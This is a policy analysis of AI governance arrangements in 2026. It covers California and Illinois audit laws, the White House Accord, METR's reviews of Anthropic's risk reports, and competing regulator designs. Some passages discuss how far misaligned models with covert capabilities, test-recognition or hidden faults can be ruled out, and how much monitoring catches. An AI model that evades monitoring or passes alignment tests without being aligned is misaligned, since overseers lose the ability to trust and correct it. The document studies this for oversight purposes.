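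The administration finished a framework for these previews in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials did not publish the rules and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Without seeing the rules, a smaller lab can't tell whether officials treat it like its larger rivals.

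In June the government also intervened much more bluntly. Just after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5, the administration ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

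Weeks later, Bailey complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) that officials had explained neither the restrictions nor the decision to lift them. Anonymous officials mentioned that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted in June, had overlooked the weakness for eight months, or knew something it didn't publish.

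Bailey wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and connect it to the national security agencies. He also favours a proposal from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to score the severity of a model's risks, and would tie each score to a response fixed in advance. This would make the government's reactions more predictable, as the American nuclear regulator's colour ratings do, but inaccurate scores could lead to the wrong responses.

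### State laws on documents and audits

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The law exempts the incident reports from public records requests.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind the law. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, since they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check.

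A year after the law passed, most of the unfinished work listed in the report involves verification. California needs more organisations that can evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports to review first.

All this requires experts, and the later jobs of the report's contributors show how small the profession is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another writer has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

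Other states have copied parts of SB 53, and some have gone further by requiring or preparing for outside audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the main laws:

- Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and sets rules on what auditors can see and what companies must publish.
- California is creating a register of AI auditors and will prohibit anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A second law asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors.
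- Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, so a bill could follow in early 2027.

California has arranged to register auditors, but no one has settled what they should check. Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit. An Illinois auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework, but a company will pass easily if its framework is undemanding.

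The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on these laws, compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a client's books. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But a bad audit harms the auditor's reputation only if someone discovers it. Enron's creditors were almost certain to notice when it ran out of money, whereas the danger in an AI model may go unnoticed for years, leaving the reputation of the auditor who approved it intact.

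Congress could also override state laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

### The White House Accord

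In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
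| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding". It sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, and none of its five commitments mentions publishing the findings. The auditor is also due to be in place a month before the standards are. Because these standards are internal, six auditors could end up checking six companies against different standards.

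In February 2027 the White House will be able to count how many companies met each deadline. That is a useful check on whether the companies kept their promises, but it doesn't measure whether any model has become safer. The companies will also hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The American arrangements let different people see different things:

| Arrangement | What officials see | What outside reviewers see | What the public sees |
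|---|---|---|---|
| Federal previews | Models that companies choose to share | Nothing | Very little, since the rules are private |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents | Nothing beyond what is public | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois's audit law | Published documents and audit results | Internal material that the law opens to auditors | Frameworks, risk summaries and some audit results |
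| The Accord | What companies volunteer | What each company shows its auditor | Plans for safety controls |

### METR's review of Anthropic

A review from October 2026 shows what an outside reviewer can achieve without legal powers. Anthropic had written a long report, *Risk Report* (2026), on the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July, including one unreleased model. The report argues in eight main claims that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

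The third claim is that a severe hidden fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a study of how it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports at most "unlikely", so the claim depends on how strong the evidence is when combined.

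Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds that the model is sound, and that each of four lines of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it has a hidden fault. If the four are independent, the odds that the model is sound rise to 3⁴ = 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1% chance of a hidden fault. But if all four share a weakness, such as the model recognising tests, together they may be worth little more than one. The odds would then be about 3 to 1, and the chance of a hidden fault about 25%.

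METR, the American evaluator, reviewed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

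METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The public version of the report omitted some examples that METR could read. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who had read everything Anthropic published would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could have learned this only from METR.

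METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published just over two weeks later, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, rapid improvement is a reason to repeat the review soon.

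For that later assessment, in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR saw far more than it had in October, but readers had to take more on trust because in October it could publish everything it wrote.

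METR's reviews seem to influence what Anthropic writes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about models automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's review may not have been the reason, because Anthropic cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

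### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that starting in October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, though it can redact sensitive information.

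Gyges (2026), the strongest critic of this arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close to a client's employees might have to decline the audit. Gyges is right about authority, which is the main difference between METR and a bank supervisor. But METR criticised Anthropic's reports this year, so its reviews are hard to dismiss as a formality.

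Working inside the company may make auditors' ties to it closer. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, shares her worry. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

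Access to employees is of little use if they are afraid to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

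Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage frank conversation either way. An engineer who has read about them doesn't know which remark to a reviewer might get her fired. A company could reduce the problem by giving staff a written list of what they may not tell an approved reviewer and allowing everything else. A law could go further and forbid companies from punishing staff for answering a reviewer's questions.

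### Four designs for a regulator

Four proposals would replace or supplement these arrangements. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a federal commission. Gadinis wants an independent board to write standards and a profession of auditors to check compliance with them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one.

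| | Hassabis's standards body | Sunstein's commission | Gadinis's standards and auditors | Hadfield and Clark's private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the staff | AI companies | The government, or AI companies through a compulsory charge | A foundation pays the board; in accounting, clients pay the auditors | The companies they regulate |
| Who judges their work | A governing board and a federal supervisor, if it copies FINRA | Courts review its rules and penalties | Public regulators can veto board members | The government, which audits and licenses them |
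| What they measure | Dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | Companies' disclosures, and perhaps each rule's costs and benefits | Whether a company followed the written standard | Results that the government chooses, such as accident rates |
| Who might trust them | AI companies | People who trust the president and the courts | Foreign governments, as in accounting | Voters, where they can see the results |

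Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The White House has been considering a version developed with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. With industry funding, a regulator could pay testers more than the civil service does, which would help it keep them. But FINRA, which oversees brokers, learns of many of its failures because customers complain when a dishonest broker takes their money, and a body that tests for rare disasters would not have such complaints to alert it.

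Sunstein's commission would have five members and could investigate, demand reports, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. He suggests it might have to publish a report on AI's dangers within 90 days. He is undecided about licensing and about charging AI companies for the commission's costs, and calls all his notes tentative.

He also suggests that the commission might generally have to weigh costs and benefits. Suppose that a rule would cost $1 billion a year and that the disaster it guards against would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of disaster by at least

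1 billion / 10 trillion = 1/10,000

By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without an event to show even that the total risk was below 1 in 10,000. The commission would therefore have to rely on its experts' estimates, which companies would challenge in court.

Gadinis bases his plan on the history of international accounting standards. The accounting profession's bodies created a committee to write them in 1973, and the profession controlled it for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the committee became a board independent of the industry that paid for it. Members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation that they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it. More than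 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

He thinks AI companies already have most of what such a board would need. For example, through its internal review of sensitive uses, Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies lack an independent party to confirm that they followed their own procedures.

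The accounting history is good evidence that a private board can win trust abroad. It is weaker evidence that auditors can be trusted, because auditors may not be independent even when the board that sets their standards is. The companies that Arthur Andersen audited, including Enron, chose and paid it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a new body to inspect audit firms, so American accounting did need a public overseer. Checks of procedure can also turn into the rituals that Michael Power described.

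Hadfield and Clark want governments to choose an outcome, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, instead of prescribing procedures. Private regulators would then compete to find the best way of achieving it. Hadfield and Clark think these regulators would invest in new tools that governments are unlikely to build, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.

This could work well for common harms. If banks under one regulator approve 200 fraudulent transactions in every 10,000 and similar banks under another approve 100, the government can soon see which regulator is better. The government would have no such figures for disasters. Companies would have a reason to hire the most lenient regulator, and the government would find it hard to tell that regulator from a good one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model won't suit every circumstance, and it probably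 doesn't suit preventing AI catastrophes.

Clark works for Anthropic and Hassabis runs a rival, so two of the four plans come partly from companies that the new body would oversee. This doesn't make them bad, but both plans would have the industry pay the people who check it.

Hadfield also proposes a simpler first step in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Developers would have to register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested them and what risks they know of. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a registration could quickly take a dangerous model off the market. Clerks could do much of the daily work, though deciding when to suspend a registration would need expert judgement.

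### Five unresolved questions

Hassabis's plan drew a detailed response in July 2026 from Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Kat Duffy. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but list five questions that it leaves open:

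- How can it be independent if the industry pays for it? Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, and the ratings lost public trust. FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too.
- How will it protect national security? Its findings could help an attacker, and its access to every lab's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies.
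- Who will accept its authority? Foreign governments may not defer to an American body that industry funds. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Will it get access and talent? Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and employ most of the people who can test frontier models well.
- What will it measure? There is no settled science of testing these models, and a certificate can't vouch for a system that changes afterwards.

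They recommend separating three functions from the start: defining "safe" and "tested", building the testing tools, and running the evaluations. Money from AI companies should never influence the definitions. The industry could instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

The separation handles the most direct conflict of interest well, because no company would pay the people who decide what counts as passing. The middle function is not entirely neutral. If every evaluator uses the same industry-built tools, a weakness in those tools will affect every evaluation, and companies will know the tools better than the evaluators do. Evaluators would still need money for their own methods.

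Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make precise claims that an auditor could prove false. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. She argues that researchers can't develop standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. Her argument is a strong one against heavy redaction, and it conflicts with Hadfield's confidential register. But a government could keep most of a register private and still publish the test methods and the reasoning behind its decisions.

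### Independence from the president

For 90 years Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two employment boards while their lawsuits continued. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Sunstein sees a few other possible exceptions but thinks Congress probably could not make an AI commission independent.

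The case for presidential control is that voters can punish a president for bad regulation but can't remove a commissioner. This argument is weaker for an AI safety agency, because voters may not notice bad regulation. A president who told examiners to approve a friendly company's model would probably face no consequences unless something went wrong, and by then he might have left office.

Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove commissioners only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, though breaking it might embarrass the president. This protection seems weak. In September 2026, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

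The ruling affects the other designs less directly. A private standards board can choose its own members without asking the president. But once developers need the board's approval to sell a model, an official has to enforce that requirement, and the president can fire federal officials. In the Treasury's plan, the new body would report to a Treasury official. State agencies are better protected because the president can't fire California's officials, for example, but Congress can override the laws they enforce.

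### The case against a new agency

Gadinis takes the ruling as a reason not to create an agency at all. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet department, and Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis objects that each plan would let an official the president can fire make a decision worth billions of dollars to a company. Companies would then have good reason to court the president instead of improving their safety work.

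Others think self-regulation deserves a chance. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026). He calls it a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions unanswered. A voluntary standard is also easier to change than a statute, which matters when nobody is sure what to measure. Cotra's doubts about the science could also support the case for trying self-regulation, because an agency that has to certify models before good tests exist will be tempted to certify whatever it can test.

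These are good reasons not to give a new agency a wide licensing power immediately, but they are less convincing as reasons to have no agency. Gadinis's worry about political favours applies at least as much without one. In June 2026, when there was no AI regulator, the White House forced a company to withdraw two models, without published standards, a written explanation or a clear route of appeal. A law could at least require an agency under the president's control to give reasons that a court could review.

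Self-regulation also leaves the companies to decide when it has failed. If one of the six signatories has no auditor on 1 January 2027, the White House can complain but cannot impose a penalty under the accord. A modest alternative would expand CAISI, register models and require outside audits, but would not give officials any power to block releases until the tests improve. Officials would learn more than they do now, and Congress would have better evidence for deciding whether those officials need stronger powers.
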